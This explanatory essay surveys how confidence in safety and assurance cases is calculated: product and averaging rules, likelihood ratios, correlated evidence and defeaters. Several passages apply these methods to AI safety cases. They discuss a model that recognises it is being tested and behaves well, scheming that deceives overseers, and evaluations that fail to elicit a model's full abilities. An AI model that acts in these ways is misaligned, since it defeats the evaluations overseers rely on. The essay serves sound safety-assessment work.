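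Under both rules, adding a claim that carries some doubt lowers the result, so a team that writes out its assumptions gets a lower figure than a team that leaves them unstated. In the fragment, recording the sequence sideclaim lowers the result from 0.22 to 0.17. The doubt was there before anybody wrote it down, and an assessor of the shorter version should have allowed for it somewhere, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that.

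Graydon and Holloway found a related problem in a method by Cyra and Górski, which multiplies belief across a list of hazards and reports the result in words. In one of their examples with 20 hazards, the assessor is certain that the system's makers have dealt with four, has "very high" confidence about 13, and has "high" confidence about the other three. The method gives "very low" confidence that the system is safe. It gives the same verdict when the assessor is certain about 19 hazards and has almost no support for the twentieth. The verdict therefore doesn't distinguish a system that may need a little more evidence about many hazards from one that has a large gap in the evidence about a single hazard.

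Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both rules and now use them only in special circumstances. They found that the calculated confidence in a top claim was always very low and depended little on the shape of the argument. They still suggest using the rules as a warning, because a low product can prompt somebody to look for the cause.

### When a second claim removes doubt

A second subclaim doesn't always add another way for the argument to fail, because a team sometimes adds it to make up for the weakness of the first. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team claims that a piece of software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in operation but might if something went wrong. Testing has fallen slightly short of its target, so the team adds static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

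Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the claim on the basis of testing and 90% confident on the basis of static analysis. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%. If the two methods are independent, static analysis removes nine-tenths of that doubt as well, which leaves 0.5%. The rule is to multiply the doubts, not the confidences:

doubt in the parent claim = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ.

Confidence in the parent is then 99.5%. The product rule, applied to the same two figures, would have given 85.5%.

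The combined confidence depends on whether the methods are independent. If two subclaims each have a confidence of 49%, multiplying their 51% doubts leaves a doubt of about 26%, or a confidence of 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the true confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if both subclaims remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

The step therefore needs a sideclaim that the methods are diverse enough. With 90% confidence in that sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which they take as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, and a second analysis shouldn't lower confidence. If the methods overlapped completely, testing would still provide its 95%, so the combined confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim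 suits the seven-day fragment, where the argument fails if the activities do not follow one another, but it gives too low a figure here.

Bloomfield and Rushby still require an assessor to accept both subclaims before calculating, because the team added static analysis after finding the tests inadequate. Losing the static analysis would weaken this argument less than losing detection would weaken the seven-day claim. The team would still have an argument from testing alone, with 95% confidence, and could decide whether that was enough.

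The same choice can arise in the seven-day fragment. Suppose the developer opens a channel through which victims can report attacks, and an assessor is 50% confident that these reports would reveal any novel attack within a day. If either monitoring or the reports is enough, and they fail independently, the doubt about detection is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26. Confidence in detection then rises from 0.48 to 0.74, and confidence in the seven-day claim rises from 0.17 to 0.27. If the procedure instead requires both to work, perhaps because staff act only on attacks that a victim has confirmed, confidence in detection falls to 0.24 and confidence in the seven-day claim falls to 0.09. Coverage is the same in both versions, because in each the team has written one new claim and supported it with evidence.

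Herd and colleagues propose making the difference explicit by using a separate operation for each way claims can combine. They distinguish three cases: all the claims must hold, one claim is enough, or separate bodies of evidence bear on a single claim. In the third case, the formula depends on whether the evidence is independent. Somebody who knows the argument has to choose the operation at each step.

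### Seven results from three claims

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven rules on one example, a parent claim with three subclaims in which an assessor has confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the conditional chain, the second and third confidences become 0.89 and 0.95, because each assumes that the earlier claims are true. The last column below, which is not from their comparison, applies each formula again with the third confidence set to 0. They would reject an argument with such a claim before calculating anything.

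| Rule | How the subclaims are related | Result | Result if the third figure is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must hold, dependence unknown | 0.55 | 0 |
| Product | All must hold, independent | 0.612 | 0 |
| Conditional chain | All must hold, each builds on the last | 0.761 | 0 |
| Plain average | Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | 0.85 | 0.583 |
| Weighted average | Each covers an unequal, separate part | 0.865 | 0.705 |
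| Containment | One removes every doubt that the others remove | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Diversity | Each removes doubts independently | 0.997 | 0.985 |

(For the weighted average, the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby print has two values swapped and would give 0.86. The 0.865 comes from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the confidences in the order given.)

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 down to 0.003, a factor of 150, although the three original confidences barely differ. If all three subclaims must hold, confidence in the parent can't exceed the lowest of those confidences, 0.8. The first three results are below that limit but the other four are above it, so an assessor who used one of those four rules for a conjunction would overstate confidence in the parent.

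Not counting the parent claim, coverage in every row is 100% when all three subclaims are developed and 67% when the third is not. But the loss from leaving the third undeveloped is total, moderate or almost zero, depending on the row. Someone who knows only the coverage can't tell how large that loss is or how much finishing the subclaim would gain.

The two averages are the only rules in the table that add finished claims together. The completion percentage is the weighted average with every confidence set to 1 or 0. Anyone who reads the percentage as how close the case is to being sound is therefore treating the whole case as a set of separate parts, each contributing its share regardless of the others. Some steps in a safety case do resemble this, such as dividing the total risk among hazards. For those steps, the remaining problem is how much weight to give each part.

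## Claims and evidence of unequal weight

A weighted percentage is exactly right when the subclaims divide the total risk into separate parts and each counts in proportion to its share. This case best supports the third premise, that claims count equally or by known weights.

### Dividing the risk into parts

Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example with two hazards. Their argument has a subclaim for each hazard and a third for everything else, since the hazards might also occur together. An assessor estimates how much of the risk each subclaim covers and how confident to be in it.

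| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence within the part | Share × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| All other cases | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 90.5% |

For *n* parts with shares *w* and confidences *c*, the rule is

confidence in the parent claim = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ,

where the shares add up to 1. The step also needs a sideclaim that the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 99% confidence in that sideclaim and multiply, which gives 89.6%.

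The result can exceed 80%, the lowest of the three confidences, because that figure applies only within the third part. A weakness in that part does no harm when the system is in one of the other situations, so the 20% doubt counts for a tenth of its size, or 2 points. The other two parts add 6 points and 1.5 points, and the total doubt of 9.5 points leaves 90.5%. Taking the weighted average is therefore the same as summing the doubts again, with each scaled to its part, and subtracting the total from 100%.

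This reasoning suits a claim about a single emergency, which belongs to only one part. Over its working life, the system may well encounter both hazards, separately and together. All three subclaims then have to hold in full. If they are independent, confidence that they all hold is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68%.

A completion percentage sets each confidence to 1 or 0. If the team has finished the parts on hazards 1 and 2 but not the part on other cases, the weighted figure is 90%. If it has finished the parts on hazard 2 and the other cases but not hazard 1, the weighted figure is 40%. A plain count gives 67% either way, because two of the three parts are finished.

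The rule has three conditions, and a completion figure can break any of them:

- **No overlap.** Suppose the third part consists only of the two hazards occurring together, and the team drops it and lets each hazard claim cover the joint case. Hazard 1 now has 70% of the risk and hazard 2 has 40%, so the shares add up to 110%.
- **A complete list.** If the team has missed a hazard that carries a tenth of the real risk, it can finish every claim on its list, report 100%, and still have dealt with only 90% of the risk.
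- **Known shares.** If the true shares in the example were 10%, 30% and 60%, confidence would be 85.5% instead of 90.5%. That is a small change, because the three confidences are similar. A completion figure contains only ones and zeros, so the same mistake matters much more. With only hazard 1 finished, the figure would be 10%, not 60%.

If every claim carries the same amount of risk, the rule gives the plain average. Reading a simple count as the share of risk dealt with therefore depends on this assumption as well as the earlier conditions.

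A count also treats the completeness sideclaim as just another item, although the whole sum depends on it. Graydon and Holloway found a similar fault in a published method for calculating confidence. When they cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.1%, the method's confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Multiplying the confidences, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, would lower confidence in the system's safety from 76.5% to less than 0.1%.

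### Where weights could come from

The natural weight for a hazard is its frequency multiplied by its severity. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems that show how unevenly risk can be spread across hazards. Each system has four failure modes, and both use the same four frequencies and four severities but pair them differently. In the safer system, the worst failure is one of the rarest, yet it accounts for about 99% of the total risk. In the other system, the worst failure is the most common and accounts for practically all of the risk. A team that had finished the claims about the other three failures would report 75% progress for either system, but would have dealt with about 1% of the risk in the first and almost none in the second.

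(By their table, the total risk is 10 for the first system and a million for the second. The products for the first add up to about 1.)

Few published methods try to set weights like these. Graydon and Holloway found that when researchers weighted an argument over hazards, every example used equal weights, and the papers gave no other guidance on choosing them. Equal weights would make sense if every hazard affected safety equally, but Graydon and Holloway say this is rarely the case.

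Weights can also come from expert judgement. Zeng, Lu and Zhong, for example, use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which experts compare items two at a time and a calculation turns their comparisons into weights. But Graydon and Holloway, who examined this method and others, found no substantial evidence in any of the papers that weights from experts are trustworthy enough.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Cyra and Górski, who asked 31 master's students to choose weights for premises and then judge how well the premises supported a conclusion. When a student judged the same conclusion twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging but warn that Cyra and Górski seem to have used the same data to set up the method and to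 test it.

A team can also build weights into its software. *Quantitative Valuation for Safety*, a development ticket from the German research institute fortiss, proposes that each element of a GSN diagram store two numbers, tasks completed and total tasks, and that each branch have a weight. The tool would then calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Completed tasks would therefore count in the formula for belief, even though a completed task may have produced a bad result.

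Weights can also arise by accident. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for AI models that deal with physical space. Two measure pointing and one measures spatial reasoning from video, so a plain average gives pointing twice the weight, though nobody decided that it was twice as important. Something similar can happen within a single benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes giving the same score to an agent that sends an unnecessary notification and one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account.

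### Yamamoto's scores

*A Proposal on Evaluating Architecture using Assurance cases with Attributes* (Yamamoto, 2015) adds weighted scores to GSN diagrams so that engineers can evaluate system designs. An analyst scores each item of evidence from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied), with 0 for unknown. A goal with one item of evidence takes that item's score, and a goal with several subgoals takes the weighted average of their scores.

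Yamamoto's example is a system for managing devices on a local network. The claim that it is secure rests on three subclaims. Event monitoring and access control both score 2. Encryption scores −2, because the system sends its messages as plain text. Yamamoto considers monitoring and access control more important, so they get weights of 2/5 each and encryption gets 1/5. The score for security is

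2/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 2 + 1/5 × (−2) = 1.2.

If −2 is 0% and 2 is 100%, that is 80%, for a system whose messages anyone on the network might read.

The arithmetic is the same as Bloomfield and Rushby's. They object that Yamamoto gives no justification for it and does not limit it to subclaims that divide the problem into separate parts. In this example the two subclaims overlap, because somebody who reads a password in a plain-text message can use it to get past the access control. Their shares of the risk aren't fixed either, because an attacker can choose the weakest route, and the lack of encryption then carries more of the risk.

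Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with ten hazards. Nine score 2. For the tenth, the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that the hazard probably isn't under control, which scores −1. The hazards average 1.7. Averaging that with a score of 2 for the completeness of the hazard list gives the top claim a score of 1.85, which is close to "strongly satisfied".

Yamamoto set out to evaluate designs, and an average may fairly summarise a trade-off between, say, better monitoring and better encryption. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, and the paper sets no threshold score for that decision.

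### How much an item of evidence tells

Evidence needs a different kind of weight from claims, because the share of risk under a claim measures how much the claim matters, but not how much a particular test result should change anyone's mind about it.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. In their example, a team extensively validated its test oracle (the means of deciding whether a system's output in a test is correct) on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The old results don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, even though they look like strong support. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no value without more information, whereas a count of evidence items would include it in full.

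The standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, it is

P(E, given that C is true) ÷ P(E, given that C is false).

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it has no bearing on the claim. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. The logarithm of the ratio is called the weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

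Take the detection claim from the seven-day fragment, that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day. A team could test it by replaying variants of attacks that it already knows, which even poor monitoring would probably catch. Or it could hire outsiders to invent attacks that the team has never seen. With invented probabilities, the two tests compare as follows:

| | Replayed attacks | Outsiders' attacks |
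|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the claim is true | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of passing if the claim is false | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.19 | 9 |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 54% | 90% |

Good monitoring is slightly less likely to pass the second test than the first, but a pass on the second is far more informative because bad monitoring would probably fail it. It would take 13 independent passes on tests like the first to match one pass on the second, but a count gives every pass the same weight.

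The same result can also carry very different weight for different claims. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers an AI model that gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts. She compares how likely this result is for a model with an unacceptable rate of harm and for one with half that rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, the result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. At 1 in 1,000 it is only 1.3 times as likely, and at 1 in 100,000 about 1.003 times. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

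A test that reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with a safe one. If it gets none, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that the benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the red team had a 90% chance of success against both safe and unsafe models, a single failure would provide no evidence of safety.

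Likelihood ratios also suggest a better way to build a percentage. The ratios of independent items multiply, so their logarithms add. If an assessor starts at 50% and requires 95%, the evidence needs a combined ratio of 19. On a logarithmic scale, the outsiders' test covers about 75% of the distance to 19, and the replayed attacks cover about 6%. A percentage built this way has a fixed endpoint and weights each item by how much it shifts the odds.

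Somebody would still have to estimate the probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on them. They recommend answering the same questions with terms such as "low", "medium" and "high", which is enough to expose evidence like the old oracle results.

### When one item changes the weight of another

Even with good estimates, an item of evidence may not have a weight of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain facts affect one another that can be used to calculate probabilities. The network models a claim that a piece of software is correct, supported by the tests it passed. Engineers derive both the software and the test oracle from a written specification, so a mistake in the specification can put the same error into the software and into the oracle that is supposed to catch it.

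In the first version of the network, correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33.07% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is about 3. Bloomfield and Rushby trace part of the problem to the oracle. They have no direct way to assess it, so they add a check that the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal mistakes. The network then gives these results for cases in which the check comes out well:

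| | Without the check | Specification known to be testable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Probability of correct software after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Probability of correct software after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The tests are the same in both columns, but knowing more about the specification makes a pass more than twice as strong as evidence and makes a failure more informative too. Most of the check's value therefore comes from making the test results more informative, which a fixed number of points for each item could not represent.

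Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the input probabilities from the air, and that the relationships matter more than the values. (One of the inputs they print also doesn't match the results. With the printed value, incorrect software would pass about 14% of the time without the check and 8% with it, so the ratio would rise from about 7 to about 13.)

They also draw the same example as an ordinary argument, with subclaims that the specification is correct, the oracle is correct and the software passed its tests. They average the three confidences, 99%, 92% and 97%, to get 96%. This breaks their own condition for using averages, because the subclaims are not separate parts of the risk and a bad specification can corrupt all three. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores this dependence and offer the network as the remedy.

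### Ten evaluations with one weakness

Dependence between items matters most when a team has many of the same kind. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, describes a model that writes a skill, works out what the skill is for, generates test examples and judges the results. If the model misunderstood the goal at the start, every favourable judgement can reflect that mistake.

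*SCAFFOLD* illustrates the effect with a standard formula. If *n* items all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent items. Ten items with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1, and no number of further items would bring the total above 1.12. The formula is only an illustration, because evaluators rarely know the correlation.

A shared blind spot can be worked out more directly. Suppose a safe model passes every evaluation and an unsafe one passes each with a probability of 10%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the method doesn't work on an unsafe model at all, perhaps because the model recognises that it is in a test and behaves well. An unsafe model would then pass every time. With these invented numbers, and a starting confidence of 50% that the model is safe, the results are:

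| Evaluations passed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.9 | 87.3% |
| Two, same method | 16.8 | 94.4% |
| Ten, same method | 20 | 95.2% |
| Two, different methods with unrelated blind spots | 47.6 | 97.9% |

The third to tenth evaluations together add less than one percentage point. However many more the team runs, the ratio can't exceed 20, because there is always a 1-in-20 chance that an unsafe model would pass them all. A single evaluation by a second method adds more than nine repetitions of the first do. Kaur makes the more general point that if a model detects testing and uses one strategy in every test, that strategy limits how much the evaluations can reveal together.

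Reviewers have raised this concern about a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the case for relying almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour without arguing that such tests are enough. Traditional safety engineering would combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, independent assessment and other kinds of evidence.

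Research has found signs of overlap both within and between AI benchmarks. In the audit of physical AI benchmarks, scores on one benchmark were among the strongest predictors of scores on seven of the other eleven. *BenchScope* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a small selection of questions could predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that many safety scores rise and fall with a model's general capability. A developer with ten good safety scores may therefore have mostly measured its model's general capability ten times.

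Other findings point the opposite way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to agree, but correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label (refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median correlation between safety benchmarks for AI agents was only 0.22. The *Taxonomy* paper found that four such benchmarks agreed on rankings no better than chance.

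The 0.22 correlation describes how benchmarks rank different models, but a safety case depends on whether several evaluations of one model would be wrong together. Putting 0.22 into the formula therefore does not show that ten benchmarks are worth more than three independent ones. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* paper, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Two of these 34 could rank models in unrelated orders and still both miss a harm that occurs only outside a sandbox. Low agreement may also mean that the benchmarks measure different things, in which case a good result on one is not further evidence for the claim that the other supports.

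A team that wants different methods has to say what makes them different. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. Choosing from several categories is a reasonable start, but the methods may still share blind spots. For example, an expert who has read only the team's test reports will share any errors in them. *SCAFFOLD* treats the value of diverse sources as a hypothesis to test.

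Bloomfield and Rushby suggest developing a theory of why a particular combination works. For ordinary software, a team could show that a certain kind of testing finds some classes of fault and that static analysis finds others. For the AI model above, a second method would have to work even if the model could detect that it was being tested. Without such a method, all ten passes depend on the assumption that the model did not detect the tests, and evidence that it did would undermine them all.

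## Doubts that undo finished work

The fourth premise of the argument for the percentage is that finished work stays finished. But a finished claim in a safety case may have to be reopened, because it depends on what people know, and they may later learn something that counts against it. Evidence can also go out of date. A test result supports a claim about the version of the system the team tested, so one software update can reopen every claim that rests on such tests, even if nobody has made a mistake.

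### Open, refuted and accepted doubts

Only rebutting defeaters show that a claim is false. The other two types, undermining and undercutting defeaters, attack the evidence and the reasoning respectively. They leave the claim without an argument, which is enough to reopen the claim in a safety case. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) give the example of an argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If he was born in London, the argument fails, but he may well be British.

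*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets developers and reviewers attach a defeater to any part of a case. A defeater can start as a vague feeling that something is wrong, which somebody later makes specific and investigates. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the team can keep the defeater as a note for later readers with the same worry. If the investigation confirms it, the team has to change the argument and perhaps the system.

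The team can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt without showing it to be mistaken. Barrett and colleagues found that this option may not be available for the defeater against detection in the seven-day fragment. To accept it, experts would have to estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day, and how much harm it would do. But the developer monitors for novel attacks because nobody can foresee what they will look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers in this position put more weight on resilience, and argue that it will be sufficient.

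### How a doubt spreads

In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported, and its status depends on what lies beneath it and on any defeaters. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it attacks, such as "monitoring does not detect all novel attacks within 1 day". An exploratory defeater only calls something into question. The main rules are as follows:

| Situation | Status of the claim |
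|---|---|
| The claim has nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| The team has marked the claim as an assumption and justified it | True |
| All its subclaims and any sideclaim are true | True |
| Any of its subclaims or its sideclaim is false or unsupported | Unsupported |
| A defeater against it is still open | Unsupported |
| The investigation sustains an exploratory defeater | Unsupported |
| The investigation sustains an exact defeater | False |
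| The investigation refutes an exploratory defeater, or the team accepts it as a residual doubt | Same as without the defeater |

An exploratory defeater never makes a claim false, because it may be correct without contradicting the claim. A false subclaim leaves its parent and every claim above it, including the top claim, unsupported, but it doesn't make the parent false. In the seven-day fragment, a quick revision could make up for slow detection. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that inferring a false parent from a false subclaim would be the logical fallacy of denying the antecedent.

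Suppose all five claims in the seven-day fragment are supported, and a reviewer then points out that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. While that defeater is open, the detection claim is unsupported and so is the seven-day claim at the top, which leaves 3 of 5 claims supported, or 60%. If someone also produces evidence that executives ignore the shutdown protocol, the removal claim becomes unsupported and the figure falls to 40%. The seven-day claim was already unsupported, so the second defeater doesn't affect it further.

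The software that applies these rules, Clarissa/asce, treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. It checks that evidence is present, but people have to judge its quality. A case that nobody has reviewed can therefore have every claim marked true, and the share of supported claims may be highest just before the first serious review. Developers can also insert temporary assumptions in place of missing evidence, to check that the argument that depends on it would work. This is sensible, but a count of supported claims will include those assumptions until evidence replaces them.

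Bloomfield and colleagues' assessments strictly apply only to closed cases, which have no unsupported claims and no active defeaters. But the software can also produce approximate results for open cases, which the researchers say can help a team estimate progress or decide where to direct its effort.

### From 90% to 60%

Suppose the top claim of a safety case rests on 20 subclaims, each that an AI model can't do a particular dangerous thing. All 20 must hold, and the team has supported 18 of them, or 90%. A reviewer then shows that six of the 18 depend on the assumption that the evaluations drew out the model's full ability. With better instructions and a few software tools, the model completes some practice tasks it had failed before, so those six subclaims are no longer supported. That leaves 12 of 20, or 60%.

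The top claim was unsupported at 90% because two subclaims were missing, and it is still unsupported at 60%. The weakness the reviewer found was already there when the team reported 90%, so the model is no more dangerous than before, and the lower figure is better informed.

The drop appears only if the team counts supported claims. Claim coverage stays at 90% because all six claims still lead down to evidence, and coverage doesn't take into account what the reviewer found.

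A fall of 30 points doesn't measure how much work is lost. One new round of evaluations, with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, might restore all six claims at once. It might instead show that the model has one of the dangerous abilities, and the team would then have to change the model or argue for its safety another way. The two claims that were missing from the start could still take longer than either the new evaluations or that further work.

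A shared assumption also makes the size of a setback hard to predict. If the team had given the assumption a 10% chance of failing, the expected loss would have been 0.6 claims and the average figure 87%, but the actual figure could only stay at 90% or fall to 60%. With six independent assumptions, one for each claim and each with a 10% chance of failing, the average would also be 87%, but the chance of losing all six claims would be one in a million.

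Barrett and colleagues' checklist for AI developers includes this kind of doubt, since developers may learn that evaluation methods like theirs have failed to draw out an ability. They also asked 50 instances of a small language model to estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters from the published cyber case would hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven defeaters and 19% for the eighth, so about five of the eight would be expected to hold. The estimates are rough, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to deal with most of the defeaters. Still, a team that supported the affected claims without addressing those defeaters should expect to reopen some of the claims.

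### Counting doubts instead of claims

If doubts can undo finished claims, one could measure progress by counting the doubts eliminated. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that scientists support a theory by ruling out the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adapted this idea to assurance cases and later called their approach eliminative argumentation. A team lists the doubts about a claim, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate each one. If it has eliminated *i* out of *n* defeaters, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of *i*/*n*, a term Goodenough and colleagues take from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

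Their example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes every run of that block fail. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully. They count eight doubts:

| Type of defeater | Doubts | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Each of the four blocks may contain an egregious error | 3 of 4 |
| Undercutting | A successful run may not rule out an egregious error | 1 of 1 |
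| Undermining | The method of judging the test may be wrong, the results may be from another version, or the record of which blocks ran may be wrong | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | 4 of 8 |

(The undercutting doubt goes because of the definition, since a block that has run successfully cannot contain an error that makes every run fail.)

Goodenough and colleagues say that a result such as 4/8 must not be reduced to 1/2 or written as 0.5. A score of 1/2 would mean that the team knew of two doubts and had one left, while 4/8 means that it knows of eight and has four left. The score is also not the probability that the claim is true. If each of a program's four blocks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 99.6% chance of having none before testing. Successfully testing three blocks raises that chance only to 99.9%, but it raises the score for the rebutting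 doubts from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the score because it shows what the test contributed.

The score also depends on how the team frames the argument. The program has two paths, and the test follows one of them. If the team argues that neither path contains an egregious error, it starts with two rebutting doubts and the same test eliminates one, so the score is 1/2 instead of 3/4, though one doubt remains either way. In a later report from 2015, Goodenough and colleagues advise practitioners to look at the number of doubts remaining rather than the fraction.

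Counting doubts instead of supported claims produces a much smaller drop in the 20-claim example. Suppose each claim starts with one doubt, and the team has eliminated 18 of the 20. The reviewer's discovery affects six claims, but the method counts a shared doubt only once, so the score goes from 18/20 to 18/21. Goodenough and colleagues advise against converting these scores to percentages, but doing so would show a fall from 90% to 86%, whereas the share of supported claims falls to 60%.

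### A rank turned into a count

The most detailed criticism of this measure comes from a NASA researcher, Graydon (2016), who went back to Cohen's work in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* and found that Cohen's Baconian probability was a rank. Cohen's example was research into whether bees can tell colours apart. A scientist lists, in order of importance, the other factors that might explain the bees' behaviour, such as the shape or smell of the food. Each test varies one more of these factors along with all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the third test has therefore also passed the first two, and has better support than one that passed only the first two.

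This order lets Cohen compare scores without assuming that the tests are equally important. Goodenough and colleagues drop the order, so a score of 2/3 can mean that any two of the three doubts have been eliminated. Graydon shows why that matters with two doubts about a set of test results. The first is that engineers tested the wrong version of the software, and the second is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives a score of 1/2, though the second is so unlikely that some readers would find it absurd.

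Goodenough and colleagues knew that defeaters differ in importance. They replied in later work that developers would not list trivial ones, just as they would not pad a safety case with extremely unlikely, almost harmless hazards. Graydon answers that even honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as with the blocks and paths. The count could still be useful if most defeaters were about equally important, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had tested this. He recommends renaming the measure and telling readers that nobody has validated it.

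One attempt to build on the count shows how it can mislead. *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (2016) turns the two numbers into a curve over the possible levels of confidence. By Graydon's account, the method measures uncertainty by the width of the curve between its two inflection points. With *e* doubts eliminated and *r* remaining, the width is

2 ÷ (*e* + *r* − 2) × √[(*e* − 1)(*r* − 1) ÷ (*e* + *r* − 3)].

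This gives 0.25 for 8 of 10 doubts eliminated and 0.18 for 16 of 20, so the second claim appears more certain. But it has four open doubts instead of two, and any one of them might defeat it.

Some practitioners use eliminative induction without calculating a number. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used it for its 2018 certification. The company calls the approach "still not quantitative" but says it seems to make the assurance case more honest, though this is the company's account of its own practice rather than a test of the method.

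Two of the measure's inventors have also used a coarser scale. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) rates confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, with a written rule for which combination of evidence justifies each level. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together support moderate confidence that it doesn't, and adding a formal proof raises this to high. A team with only the inspection and tests has 67% of the evidence items, but the rule shows how much confidence the proof would add.

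### Doubts nobody has found

The *n* in *i*/*n* is the number of doubts people have identified. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form of an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", and stress that the ellipsis matters because nobody knows the full list of exceptions. A score of 10/10 therefore means that the team has eliminated every doubt it has thought of, and a team that thought of only two can also get a perfect score, 2/2.

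Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that when a team lists its doubts, a reviewer has to ask whether the team has found them all, instead of whether the subclaims fully support the top claim. Answering that question needs its own argument, perhaps about the experience of the people who looked and the method they used, and some doubt will remain even then.

People look less hard for problems when they expect to find none. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. A count of open doubts would have looked excellent, because people so sure of the aircraft's safety would have raised few.

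Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of searching, first by the team, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

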